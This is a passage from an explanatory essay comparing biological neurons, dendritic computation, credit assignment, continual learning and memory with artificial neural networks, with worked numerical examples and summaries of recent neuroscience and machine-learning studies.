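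*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, as published in *Neuron* in 2021, reports that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to match the simulated cell. When the researchers removed the cell's NMDA receptors, a fully connected network with one hidden layer was enough. The dendrites still had their branching shape, so the shape alone did not require a deep network.

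People have since summed up this work as "one neuron equals a deep network". The number of layers, however, is a fact about the cell and the emulator together. A convolutional network has no memory of its own, and has to reconstruct the present state of the cell from a record of its past inputs. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that this mismatch explained much of the size. They designed an emulator, the ELM neuron, that keeps a state as real cells do. It has a set of memory units, each of which fades at its own rate. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer looks at the current inputs and the old memories and proposes a change Δm, and each memory unit m then becomes

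m(t) = κm(t − 1) + c(1 − κ)Δm(t)

where κ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the unit forgets and c scales the change. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the prediction.

Spieler and colleagues used the same simulated cell, with its 1,278 input channels, and the same standard of accuracy. A variant called Branch-ELM, which first adds up the inputs of neighbouring synapses, needed the fewest adjustable numbers of all. An ordinary artificial unit with 1,278 inputs has 1,279 of them, counting the bias, so each emulator's size can also be expressed in ordinary units:

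| Emulator | Adjustable numbers | Equivalent in ordinary units |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | about 10 million | about 7,800 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent network) | 266,000 | about 210 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | about 40 |
| Branch-ELM neuron | 8,000 | about 6 |

By this measure, the same cell is equivalent to six ordinary units or nearly eight thousand, depending on the emulator. The smallest figure is the most informative because it sets an upper limit on how many units are needed, and a better design might lower it again. But a single unit was not enough. Accuracy fell considerably when Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer, and the emulator needed between 10 and 20 memory units, far more than simple models of neurons have.

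All these figures describe a simulation receiving random input. The simulation omits processes such as lasting changes in the synapses and the effects of neuromodulators, so the figures don't account for them. On the other hand, the brain may not use everything the cell can do.

An additive model can fit recordings from whole populations of neurons well even if the individual cells do more than add their inputs. Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, cites an analysis of mouse recordings in which adding up the separate influences of a few other neurons accounted for more than 90% of the uncertainty about whether a cell would fire. In the worm *C. elegans* the figure was 62%. Dehghani warns against concluding from this that the cells themselves just add. In a hypothetical neuron with two branches of three inputs each, the chance of firing is 6%, rising by 40 percentage points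 for each branch whose inputs are all active. An additive model given all six inputs captures only 55% of the information they hold about the output. Given only a single summary variable for the whole cell, it captures nearly 99% of the information in that variable, but the variable holds less information than the six inputs. A coarse measurement can therefore hide the computation in the branches, which is a good reason not to infer the mechanism from the recordings. The example does not show how much of the hidden computation matters for behaviour.

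### What universal approximation guarantees

The universal approximation theorem is the usual reason for thinking that richer neurons cannot put any function out of a network's reach. Mathematicians proved the best-known versions in 1989. Take any continuous function g on a bounded region of inputs, such as all lists of ten numbers between 0 and 1, and any margin of error, however small. Then there is a network with one hidden layer,

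N(x) = a₁f(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₙf(wₙ·x + bₙ),

that stays within the margin everywhere in the region. This holds for max(0, z) and almost any other nonlinear f. A dendrite that turns a bounded set of inputs into an output by some continuous rule is covered, whatever the chemistry behind it.

The theorem does not limit the number of units, n, and for some functions n must be very large unless the network is deep. For example, suppose a function rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls in a straight line back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Two units compute it, as 2max(0, x) − 4max(0, x − ½). Applying the function 20 times in a row, each time to the previous result, produces a zigzag with 2²⁰ (about a million) straight pieces. A network with 20 layers of two units each computes this zigzag exactly. In a network with a single hidden layer, each unit adds at most one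 bend, so the same zigzag takes about a million units.

The work on the pyramidal cell shows how little the theorem helps with finding the weights. A convolutional network is a fully connected network in which many weights are zero and many others are equal, so some fully connected network must imitate the cell as well as the convolutional one does. Beniaguev and colleagues searched for one and did not find it. The networks they tried may have been too small, or training may not have led to the right weights. The theorem also guarantees nothing about inputs outside the region, even for a network that fits perfectly inside it.

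Richer units therefore change how many artificial units a network needs to represent a function, and possibly how easily training finds it, but not whether a network can represent it. The deep networks in commercial use do lack dendrites, but dendrites aren't necessary for whatever the simulated pyramidal cell computes, because an ordinary network can imitate the cell closely with a trivial amount of computation. For a whole brain, estimates of the computing power required differ greatly depending on whether they use a factor of six or a factor of eight thousand. But these estimates are for copying a brain cell by cell, which a machine doesn't have to do to replace a worker.

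In artificial networks, complex neurons and orderly wiring can also partly substitute for each other. Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, trained networks of ELM neurons to recognize spoken digits. In some networks, each neuron received a band of neighbouring sound frequencies. In others, it received the same number of frequencies picked at random. The orderly wiring gave better accuracy when the neurons had few memory units, but the advantage disappeared when they had many. In a gesture-recognition task, the advantage shrank but did not disappear.

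Richer units may still be better for some tasks. Spieler and colleagues tested larger ELM neurons on Pathfinder-X, in which a model receives an image one pixel at a time, about 16,000 in all, and must decide whether a path connects two points. The ELM neuron was right over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, while many transformer-based models learned nothing. The result is a reason to experiment with richer units, but these were fairly small models trained only for this test, so it isn't evidence of a limit on today's large models.

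### A task rule in the dendrites of mice

In October 2026, Xu Ninglong's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published a study in *Science* that many news reports presented as a lesson for AI. Zheng's *China Science Daily* article, *Chinese scientists crack the "microscopic code" of brain decisions* (2026), gives the fullest account of the experiment. A mouse with its head held still heard a tone and, to get water, had to choose left or right depending on whether the tone was low or high. The experimenters occasionally moved the boundary between "low" and "high" without warning. Tones between the old and new boundaries then required the opposite choice, which the mouse could learn only from which choices brought water.

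While the mice did this, the researchers recorded calcium signals from the apical dendrite and the cell body of the same layer 5 neurons in the auditory cortex. The dendrites mainly reflected the rule the mouse had inferred, while the cell bodies mainly reflected the tone. When the researchers activated a type of inhibitory cell that suppresses the apical dendrites, the signal for the mouse's choice in the cell bodies became much weaker. *Dendritic computation for rule-based flexible categorization* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from the same group, describes the same task and concludes that the dendrites' rule signal is essential for the cell's output.

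*Tuft dendrites in frontal motor cortex enable flexible learning* links such dendrites to behaviour in another part of the cortex. Researchers activated cells that inhibit the dendrites while mice adapted to a rule change. The mice relearned less well, but what they had already learned was unaffected.

These findings are important for understanding how cortex handles changing rules, but combining the rule with the tone does not require a dendrite, or even a hidden layer. Suppose the pitch p runs from 0 to 10, and an input r is 0 under the first rule, where the boundary is 6, and 1 under the second, where it is 4. A standard unit that computes p + 2r − 6 and chooses "right" when the result is positive makes the correct choice under both rules. A pitch of 5, for example, gives −1 under the first rule and +1 under the second. Inferring r from the rewards is harder, and finding the inferred rule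 in a dendrite does not explain how the brain inferred it.

Xinhua's news report *Chinese team reveals how brain neurons support flexible decision-making* (2026) includes the team's finding that AI models adjust their answers by mechanisms very different from the brain's. *Why is the human brain more flexible than AI?*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, goes further. It says that AI lacks the computation that happens inside biological neurons, and that this is an important reason why AI needs masses of data while people learn from a few examples.

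Zhang and colleagues make no claim about AI in their abstract. Recording from and suppressing dendrites in mice cannot show why language models need so much text, because neither procedure measures how many examples a learner would need if its units were different. The mice are also a poor example of quick learning, since according to Zheng each needed about two months of training to master the task.

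According to Zheng, Xu suggests that if engineers gave each artificial unit several compartments, a network might need fewer layers and less energy, and new learning might be less likely to overwrite old. His team adds that much work remains before the biology could lead to such a system. To test the idea, researchers would have to train networks that differ only in their units, then compare how many examples and how much energy each needs to reach the same level of skill.

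## How each system learns from its errors

Richer units are of little use unless some procedure sets the connections between them well. When a network gets something wrong, any of its connections may have contributed to the error. Working out which ones to change, and in which direction, is called the credit assignment problem. Deep learning solves it with backpropagation. Nobody knows how the brain solves it, but neuroscientists have several detailed proposals and some direct evidence from an experiment on mice.

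### Backpropagation on two weights

A chain of two weights is enough to show how backpropagation works. The first weight turns the input x into h = w₁x, and the second turns h into the output y = w₂h. (The bias and the nonlinear function are left out for simplicity.) Let x = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, so that h = 0.5 and y = 1. If the correct output is t = 2, the loss, a measure of the error, is

L = ½(y − t)² = 0.5

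The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight rises. Backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards, multiplying the rates along the way:

- For the output y, the rate is y − t = −1.
- For w₂, it is (y − t) × h = −1 × 0.5 = −0.5.
- For h, it is (y − t) × w₂ = −1 × 2 = −2.
- For w₁, it is the rate for h times x, or −2 × 1 = −2.

Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss, and a small change to w₁ has four times the effect of the same change to w₂. Training multiplies each gradient by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. With a rate of 0.1, w₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and w₂ rises from 2 to 2.05. The output becomes 1.435, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.16.

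In a full network, every unit has an error signal δ, which plays the part that the rate for h played above:

δ = f′(z) × (w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …)

Here δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the error signals of the units that receive this unit's output, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights on the connections to them. f′(z) is the slope of this unit's nonlinear function at its current total z. The gradient for any weight is the receiving unit's δ times the input that arrived over that weight's connection.

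Backpropagation is efficient because it finds all the gradients in one backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. Another way to find a gradient is to change one weight slightly, run the network again and measure the change in the loss. For a transformer block with 2.1 million weights, that method would need 2.1 million extra runs for a single adjustment.

### Why the brain probably doesn't do exactly this

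David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known in 1986. Three years later, Francis Crick objected that brains were unlikely to learn this way. Critics usually judge a learning rule by whether it is local, meaning that each synapse responds only to what is physically present at or near it. Hebb's rule is local because it depends only on the activity of the two cells that the synapse connects. Backpropagation violates locality in several ways.

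The error signal for h above was (y − t) × w₂, so the backward calculation uses the same weight as the forward one. A computer can read w₂ from memory for both, but a synapse passes signals in only one direction. A brain would need a second connection running backwards with the same strength, and would have to keep the two equal as both changed. Researchers call this the weight transport problem.

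Timing is also a problem. A deep network runs forwards, stores the activity of every unit, and then runs backwards while the input is held fixed. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a brain the error would arrive only after activity had passed through the whole network, by which time the neurons might be responding to something else.

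Finally, error signals can be positive or negative, but a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes, and under Dale's principle it cannot excite some targets while inhibiting others. This is probably the easiest of the three problems to solve. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (Abel and Ullman, 2026) describes a circuit that represents each error with two channels that are never negative, so that −1 becomes 0 in the "increase" channel and 1 in the "decrease" channel. A synapse strengthens in proportion to the first and weakens in proportion to the second. The paper proves that this circuit makes exactly the same weight changes as backpropagation, provided that the forward and backward weights match.

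### Learning with the wrong feedback weights

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the backward weights don't have to match the forward weights. Their method, feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random weights. If the backward connection in the two-weight chain has a strength of 0.7 instead of 2, the gradient for w₂ is still −0.5, because it doesn't depend on that connection, but the estimate for w₁ becomes −1 × 0.7 = −0.7. After one step w₁ is 0.57 and w₂ is 2.05, and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.35, compared with 0.16 for backpropagation.

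If the backward connection happens to be −0.7, the first step lowers w₁ to 0.43 and raises the loss to about 0.63. With further steps, the wrong feedback pushes w₁, and therefore h, below zero. A positive output then requires a negative w₂, and the update for w₂ moves it in that direction. The loss climbs to about 6.7 at the eleventh step, w₂ turns negative at the fifteenth, and by the eighteenth the loss is down to about 0.02. The method is called feedback alignment because w₂ comes to have the same sign as the feedback connection. In a wide layer, about half of the random connections have the right sign from the start, so the early rise in loss is usually much smaller.

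Another solution is to let the backward weights learn. If a forward weight and its backward partner always receive the same change, and both also shrink by 1% at every step, the gap between them shrinks by 1% at every step too, leaving about 5% of it after 300 steps. Both connections link the same two cells, so the same change could in principle come from signals available to both. Weight transport is therefore a difficulty for exact backpropagation, but it does not rule out a close approximation.

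### One signal for everyone

The best-known learning signal in the brain is much simpler than any of this. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire more when a reward is better than expected, less when it is worse, and at their usual rate when it is as expected. Later work has found differences between dopamine neurons, but in the basic picture they send one number, how much better or worse the reward was than expected, to a great many synapses at once.

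A synapse can learn from such a signal by trial and error. In the two-weight chain, suppose random variation raises w₁ by 0.1 and lowers w₂ by 0.1. The output rises from 1 to 1.14 and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.37. Because the result is better than expected, the signal reinforces both changes, even though lowering w₂ alone would have raised the loss. Such errors average out only over many trials with different random combinations.

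Learning from a single broadcast signal takes more trials as the network grows. When N weights vary at random and the only feedback is a single number, the squared size of the noise in the estimated gradient is about N times that of the gradient itself, so it takes about N trials to average the noise down to the size of the gradient. Varying the activity of neurons instead of individual synapses would reduce N for a human brain from perhaps 100 trillion to 86 billion, but an 80-year life has only about 2.5 billion seconds. A single broadcast signal can teach a small circuit, but the brain probably uses other signals too. Mark Harnett, whose MIT laboratory ran the mouse experiment described below, says in a March 2026 article published by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that learning through neuromodulators works but is inefficient because all the neurons get essentially the same signal.

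Reinforcement learning in language models also starts from a single score, but the problem is less severe there. Backpropagation computes how each weight affected the probability of the answer that earned the score, so only the choice of answer relies on trial and error.

Machines can also learn without backpropagation if they can run enough copies of a model. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) trained a small language model to predict text by testing many slightly altered versions of it at each step and moving the weights towards the versions that did better. With enough versions, the model did better than a small transformer trained with backpropagation on the same amount of text per step. The comparison is weak because every altered version needs its own run and the transformer used a plain form of gradient descent, which suits transformers poorly. The best result was 3.40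 bits per byte of text, where random guessing would give 8 and large models get below 1. Still, a computer can test thousands of variations of a model on the same sentence at once, whereas a brain has to try variations one after another.

### Proposals for more specific signals

Many neuroscientists therefore look for a mechanism that gives each neuron information about its own contribution to the error. Dendrites are a popular candidate because they can keep the error signal separate from the neuron's ordinary input.

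In the simplest of the models that von Hünerbein and colleagues review, a neuron's dendrite predicts how fast the cell body will fire. A separate teaching input pushes the cell body towards the correct rate, and each synapse on the dendrite changes in proportion to

(actual rate − predicted rate) × rate of the incoming signal

If the dendrite predicts 10 spikes per second and the teaching signal drives the cell body to 15, the active synapses strengthen until the dendrite also predicts 15. Both rates are available inside the cell, so the synapse needs no signal from a distant part of the brain. In more elaborate models, signals from a higher area arrive at the apical dendrite, and local inhibitory cells learn to cancel them. When a correction changes the higher area's activity, the cancellation becomes incomplete, and the remaining signal is the error.

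Burst coding lets a neuron send two signals at once. A pyramidal cell sometimes fires a burst of several spikes in quick succession instead of a single spike, and input to its apical dendrite makes bursts more likely. In the model of Alexandre Payeur and colleagues (2021), the number of events, counting a burst as one event, carries the ordinary signal, while the share of events that are bursts carries the teaching signal. If 20% of a cell's events are usually bursts, a rise to 30% strengthens its recently active synapses and a fall to 10% weakens them. This solves the problem of negative errors, because a lower share than usual can represent one, and the cell can keep sending its ordinary signal while it learns.

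Von Hünerbein and colleagues argue that dendritic compartments are necessary for powerful learning that is fully local and has no separate phases. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that a machine needs dendrites. The compartments make up for a synapse's lack of access to distant information, whereas a computer can read any weight or activity it has stored.

Predictive coding takes a different approach, in which each layer predicts the activity of the next and the network tries to make all its prediction errors small. In the two-weight chain, one fixes the input at 1 and the output at the target, 2, and lets h settle at the value that minimizes

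E = ½(h − w₁x)² + ½(t − w₂h)²

With the original weights, the minimum is at h = 0.9. The remaining errors are 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 at the hidden unit and 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 at the output. Each weight then changes by the product of the learning rate, its input and the error at the unit it feeds, which raises w₁ by 0.04 and w₂ by 0.018. On the next normal run, the loss is about 0.41. Both weights change less than they do under backpropagation, and w₁ rises about twice as much as w₂ instead of four times as much.

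The weight changes in predictive coding are local, but its standard form, like backpropagation, still needs backward weights that match the forward ones. To settle on h = 0.9, the network has to multiply the output's error by w₂ and send it back to the hidden unit. Some versions reproduce backpropagation's updates exactly, but Abel and Ullman note that critics consider the required modifications less biologically plausible.

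Yuhang Song and colleagues named the settling process prospective configuration in a 2024 paper in *Nature Neuroscience*. Under backpropagation, the weights change first and the activity changes as a result. In prospective configuration, the activity first moves to what it should be after learning, as when h moved from 0.5 to 0.9, and the weights then change to preserve it. They illustrate the advantage with a bear that has learned to expect the sound of water and the smell of salmon when it sees a river. An injured ear then keeps it from hearing the water. Backpropagation would weaken connections that both expectations share, so the bear would also expect the smell less. If the activity settles first, the network can adjust other connections to compensate, so the bear still expects the smell.

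### Teaching signals in the cortex of mice

These proposals were hard to test because nobody knew what the correct error signal for a given neuron would be. A researcher can see that a neuron's activity changes while an animal learns a skill, but not whether more activity in that neuron would help or hurt. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by choosing how each neuron's activity would affect the task. *Nature* published the final version in February 2026, but the figures below come from the preprint.

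The researchers put six mice, with their heads held still, in front of a screen showing a striped pattern. In each mouse they chose eight or ten neurons in layer 5 of the retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the brain, and divided them at random into two equal groups. Activity in one group (P+) turned the pattern towards the horizontal, and activity in the other (P−) turned it back towards the vertical. A mouse that got the pattern to horizontal within 28 seconds received a drop of sugar water. The researchers set the difficulty so that ordinary fluctuations in activity would achieve this in about half of trials. Over the last six of the 14 days of training, the mice succeeded in 80% of trials, mainly by making the P− neurons less active while the P+ neurons stayed about as active as before.

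During the task, a microscope recorded calcium signals near the cell body and far out along the apical dendrite of the same neurons. The two signals usually occurred together, but their relative size varied. Francioni and colleagues fitted a line that predicted the size of the dendritic signal from that of the cell body, then checked whether the actual dendritic signal was larger or smaller than predicted.

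When the pattern was moving towards the target, the dendritic signals were relatively large in P+ neurons and small in P− neurons. When it was moving away, the relation reversed, whereas a broadcast signal would have affected both groups in the same way. All six mice showed this reversal. It also held among neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations, so it was not just a side effect of the cells' output. The two groups differed by only about 0.15 standard deviations on average, so the signal is faint in any one recording, though clear across hundreds.

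To test whether the mice needed these signals to learn, the team used light to activate inhibitory cells that act on the apical dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared, and the mice did not learn. Late in training, they succeeded in 56% of trials, which was not reliably better than chance.

The opposite signals are strong evidence that individual neurons in the cortex can receive feedback suited to their own role in a task. The blocking experiment is less conclusive about what that feedback does. The light also cut the rate of activity in the cell bodies by almost 80%. The researchers reset the difficulty to allow for this, but such quiet cells may still be harder to control for reasons unrelated to learning. The light was also on throughout the task, so it could have interfered with performance as well as learning. An effect on learning is more plausible given the study of frontal motor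 cortex described earlier, in which inhibiting the dendrites impaired relearning but left established skills intact, though that study concerned a different area and task.

The experiment also did not show that the brain uses backpropagation. The dendritic signals followed the change in the error from moment to moment, whereas backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues don't know where the signals come from, but suggest higher cortical areas, neuromodulators and local circuits as possible sources. They also recorded from only one layer of cells in one area. In backpropagation, one layer's error signals determine those of the layer before it, and nobody has observed this central step in the brain. The results may fit target propagation equally well, in which higher layers send back target activity instead of an error.

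### How well the alternatives work in machines

A learning rule can fit the biology and still learn poorly, so researchers train the same artificial network with the proposed rule and with backpropagation and compare the results. The differences are often modest on small networks and easy images. *Shunting Inhibition and Dendritic Branching Shape Local Credit Assignment* (Safaai, Richards and Sabatini, 2026) reports that a rule for dendrites with limited feedback was 5 to 6 percentage points less accurate than backpropagation at recognizing handwritten digits and similar images. The quality of the feedback mattered more than the details of the synapse, since an even simpler rule came close to backpropagation when each neuron received its own feedback, of the general kind that Francioni and colleagues observed.

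Harder tasks and deeper networks widen the gap. *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares three training methods on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of photograph. The first is backpropagation. The second, direct feedback alignment, sends the output's error straight to each part of the network through fixed random weights. The third, the paper's own method, replaces those weights with a small network that learns.

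| Network | Backpropagation | Fixed random feedback | Learned feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 (convolutional) | 69.2% | 44.2% | 61.3% |
| ViT-Tiny (small transformer) | 73.6% | 0.7% | 66.3% |

The transformer learned almost nothing with random feedback. Learned feedback made up most of the difference, but these figures overstate how well both alternatives work, because Lin and colleagues divided each network into three parts and still used backpropagation inside each part. On an easier set of images, dividing a ResNet-32 into 16 parts instead of four reduced its accuracy from 73% to 61% with random feedback and from 85% to 82% with learned feedback. Accuracy with backpropagation throughout was 92%. The small networks that supply the learned feedback also use gradients, so the biological problem remains on a smaller scale.

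Researchers have made progress in training deeper networks with predictive coding. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the standard version matches or approaches backpropagation in shallow networks but does badly in deeper ones, while modified versions performed comparably to backpropagation in a ten-layer network. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, trained networks of up to 128 layers, though only on simple classification tasks. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), a doctoral thesis, still describes very deep networks and ImageNet-sized data sets as the main challenge, with language models further off.

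*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) makes the widest comparison, collecting the best published result for each family of rules. Some come very close to backpropagation on ImageNet. With Weight Mirror, a method in which the backward weights learn to match the forward ones, a 50-layer network had an error rate of 23.4%, against 22.9% for backpropagation. But Weight Mirror still passes error signals back through the network, unlike Hinton's forward-forward algorithm. That algorithm runs the network on real and false examples and trains each layer to respond strongly to the real ones and weakly to the false ones. Its best accuracy on ImageNet was 26%, compared with 76% for a standard network with backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad found no strictly local rule (one that sends no error signal back through the network in any form) that matched backpropagation on full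 ImageNet or on a GPT-type language model.

That conclusion may already need qualifying. A month later, *SOLO* (2026) reported using "local learning" to pretrain language models with billions of weights. Engineers often use this term for methods that give each block of layers its own measure of error and use backpropagation within the block. Such a method could be very useful even if a synapse could not follow it.

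There are practical reasons to want local rules even if we learn nothing about brains from them. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) lists less traffic between layers, simultaneous updates to all layers and possibly lower energy use on suitable hardware. So far, though, the local rules that do best on hard tasks are those that most closely approximate the error signals of backpropagation. This is some reason to suspect that the cortex, which also learns hard tasks, has error signals that do a similar job.

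### Is backpropagation the better algorithm?

Hinton has spent much of his career looking for a way the brain might do something like backpropagation. In a 2020 review with Lillicrap and others, he argued that feedback connections in the cortex could produce differences in activity that stand in for errors. In May 2023, he told *MIT Technology Review* that he had begun to suspect that machines have a better learning algorithm than the brain. He said that a brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person.

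The comparison shows that backpropagation can store an enormous amount of knowledge in relatively few connections. But it doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect, because GPT-4 was trained on far more text than any person has read, and most of a brain's synapses serve purposes other than storing facts, such as controlling movement and interpreting vision.

Which learning algorithm is better also depends on whether connections or data are scarcer. Over an 80-year life, a brain has about 40,000 synapses for every second of experience. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 40 tokens for every weight. A learner with few connections relative to its data has to compress what it learns, while one with many has to get as much as possible out of each experience. An algorithm that is excellent in the first situation may be mediocre in the second,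 and Hinton's comparison tests only the first.

Experiments that compare learning rules on the same network and data are a fairer test, and backpropagation usually performs best in them. However, they compare it with rules that researchers have proposed for the brain, and the brain's actual rule may be better than all of them. The experimental conditions also favor backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad note that today's chips suit the large, regular calculations that backpropagation needs much better than they suit many small local updates, and engineers have spent decades choosing network designs that it trains well.

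Hinton is therefore probably right about the kind of learning that present-day machines do, with plentiful data and computation, but the more general claim is unproven. The first point is the one that matters for the argument that deep learning is limited because it lacks the brain's learning rule. Nobody yet knows what that rule is, and the known candidates make artificial networks worse at most tasks on which researchers have compared them. The argument is more plausible for work that depends on learning quickly from a few examples, where the brain's rule may have an advantage that tests on large data sets would not reveal.

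## Memory and learning after training

People keep learning after they start a job, so an accountant who catches a mistake on Monday can avoid it on Friday. A language model's weights normally stay fixed during use, so they store nothing from its conversations. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, gives this separation of training from use as one reason why backpropagation is an unlikely model of the brain.

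Developers could keep training a model on its conversations, but they would have to test it again after every change. A network also tends to lose what it learned before when it learns something new.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A single unit with two weights is enough to show the problem. Its output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 0. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 1. In task B, the first input is 1, the second is 0, and the correct output is 2.

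Training on A raises both weights to 0.5. Training on B then changes only w₁, because the second input is 0, and stops when w₁ reaches 2. The unit now gets B right, but for A it gives 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, which is further from the correct answer than before any training. Two weights are enough for both tasks, since w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1 would solve them, but the error signal during training on B doesn't reflect the damage to A.

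When a neural network learns a new skill, it can lose an old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after a network they had taught to add 1 to a number lost that skill as it learned to add 2.

The simplest remedy is to keep training on the old task. If training alternates between A and B, each round halves the error left on A, which falls below 0.002 after ten rounds. Other methods, which *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) reviews, rely less on old examples. Some discourage changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Others freeze the original network and train a small set of extra weights for each new task.

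### Fast and slow memory in the brain

Brains forget too, but learning a second language doesn't usually wipe out the first. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems to explain this. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, records an experience immediately. Only a few of its neurons fire for any one experience, so memories overlap little and do not overwrite each other. The cortex changes slowly and picks up what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus later replays recent experiences to the cortex, especially during sleep. The cortex can then learn them mixed in with older ones, much as the unit learned both tasks by alternating between them.

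In 1953, surgeons removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides of his brain. He could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he still remembered his childhood, which suggests that old memories no longer depended on the missing tissue. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that hippocampal cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept afterward. When later experiments cut short the bursts of activity in which most of this replay happens, rats learned mazes more slowly.

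The division between fast learning in the hippocampus and slow learning in the cortex is not strict. Rats that already know a layout well can learn a new item in it after a single trial, and the memory soon stops depending on the hippocampus. The cortex can evidently learn quickly when new information fits what it has already stored.

### Attention as a memory

A transformer also has a fast memory in its attention mechanism. In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) compare this kind of memory to a book with an index. The keys are like index entries, which help a reader find the right page but leave out most of its content, and the values are like the text of the pages.

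Suppose a document gives the payment terms of three customers, and a question about Acme produces the query (2, 2, 0, 0). The network multiplies the query by each key, divides by √4 because the keys have four numbers, and converts the results into proportions with the softmax function:

| Stored item | Key | Value (days) | Scaled match | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acme | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 30 | 4 | 86.7% |
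| Acme's Irish branch | (2, 0, 2, 0) | 60 | 2 | 11.7% |
| Bolt | (0, 0, 2, 2) | 90 | 0 | 1.6% |

The output is the weighted average of the values, about 34.5 days. That is close to the right answer, but the Irish branch has pulled it upwards. If every number in the query were twice as large, Acme's share would rise to 98% and the output would be 30.6. Without the softmax, the first key would count only twice as much as the second, and the average would be 40. (In a real network each value is a list of numbers, not a single one.)

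Storing a fourth customer adds a key and a value but changes no weights, so it doesn't overwrite the other three. This fast storage helps enable in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples, corrections or documents in its current input without changing its weights.

Gershman and colleagues also describe a theorem that explains forgetting in the same terms. A layer of weights trained by gradient descent behaves exactly like a memory that stores every training input as a key and the resulting correction as a value. In the two-task example, the final weights (2, 0.5) equal 0.5 × (1, 1) from task A plus 1.5 × (1, 0) from task B. The input for A matches its own key with a strength of 2, which contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1, the correct answer. But it also matches B's key with a strength of 1, which adds an unwanted 1.5. The weights still contain the correction learned for A, but the unit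 can't retrieve it without interference from B. Inputs that did not overlap, such as (0, 1) and (1, 0), would not interfere. Sparse firing in the hippocampus and the softmax in a transformer reduce such interference in different ways.

### Links to Hopfield networks and the hippocampus

John Hopfield's 1982 network stores patterns in its connections and can restore a whole pattern from a damaged part. In Gershman and colleagues' terms, it is a memory whose keys and values are the same. In 2020, Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that one retrieval step in a modern version of this network follows the same formula as attention in a transformer.

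*Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) describes a similar link between transformers and a model of the hippocampus called the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine. This model learns to predict what it will encounter as it moves. If it starts at a cat, then goes north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig, it should predict that a step west leads back to the cat, even if it has never taken that step. It therefore has to track its position and store what it found at each place. In simplified form, one step of its memory retrieval is the attention formula without the softmax, with the current position as the query, past positions as the keys and the things seen there as the values.

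Whittington and colleagues then built a transformer with the same design and let it learn its own position codes. Some of these codes resembled grid cells, neurons near the hippocampus that fire at regularly spaced locations. The transformer also learned from far fewer examples than the original model, although Whittington and colleagues caution that they had not tuned the original for speed.

These links are between transformers and models of the hippocampus, and the models may be wrong. Gershman and colleagues suggest that the brain keeps its keys in and around the hippocampus and its values in the cortex, but consider it an open question how neurons would implement such a memory. A transformer keeps an exact copy of every key and value, so its memory grows with the text, whereas a brain must fit its memories into a limited set of synapses.

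A more important difference for work is that a transformer moves nothing from its fast memory into its slow one, so its weights are the same after a session as before. A deployed model resembles Molaison, who could follow a conversation but soon forgot it. Yet even Molaison could learn new skills. Over three days he became good at tracing a shape he saw only in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising.

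Seol (2026) takes the comparison further in *The Giant Hippocampus*, arguing that engineers have built a hippocampus and wrongly use it for functions that other parts of the brain perform, such as hearing and decision-making. The resemblance doesn't support that conclusion, because transformers are also very good at recognizing speech and images.

### The case that machines must learn on the job

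Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks the lack of lasting learning is a major obstacle to replacing office workers. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to do small jobs for his show, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can do any mental work a person can.) He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these jobs and still hired a person to rewrite the transcripts.

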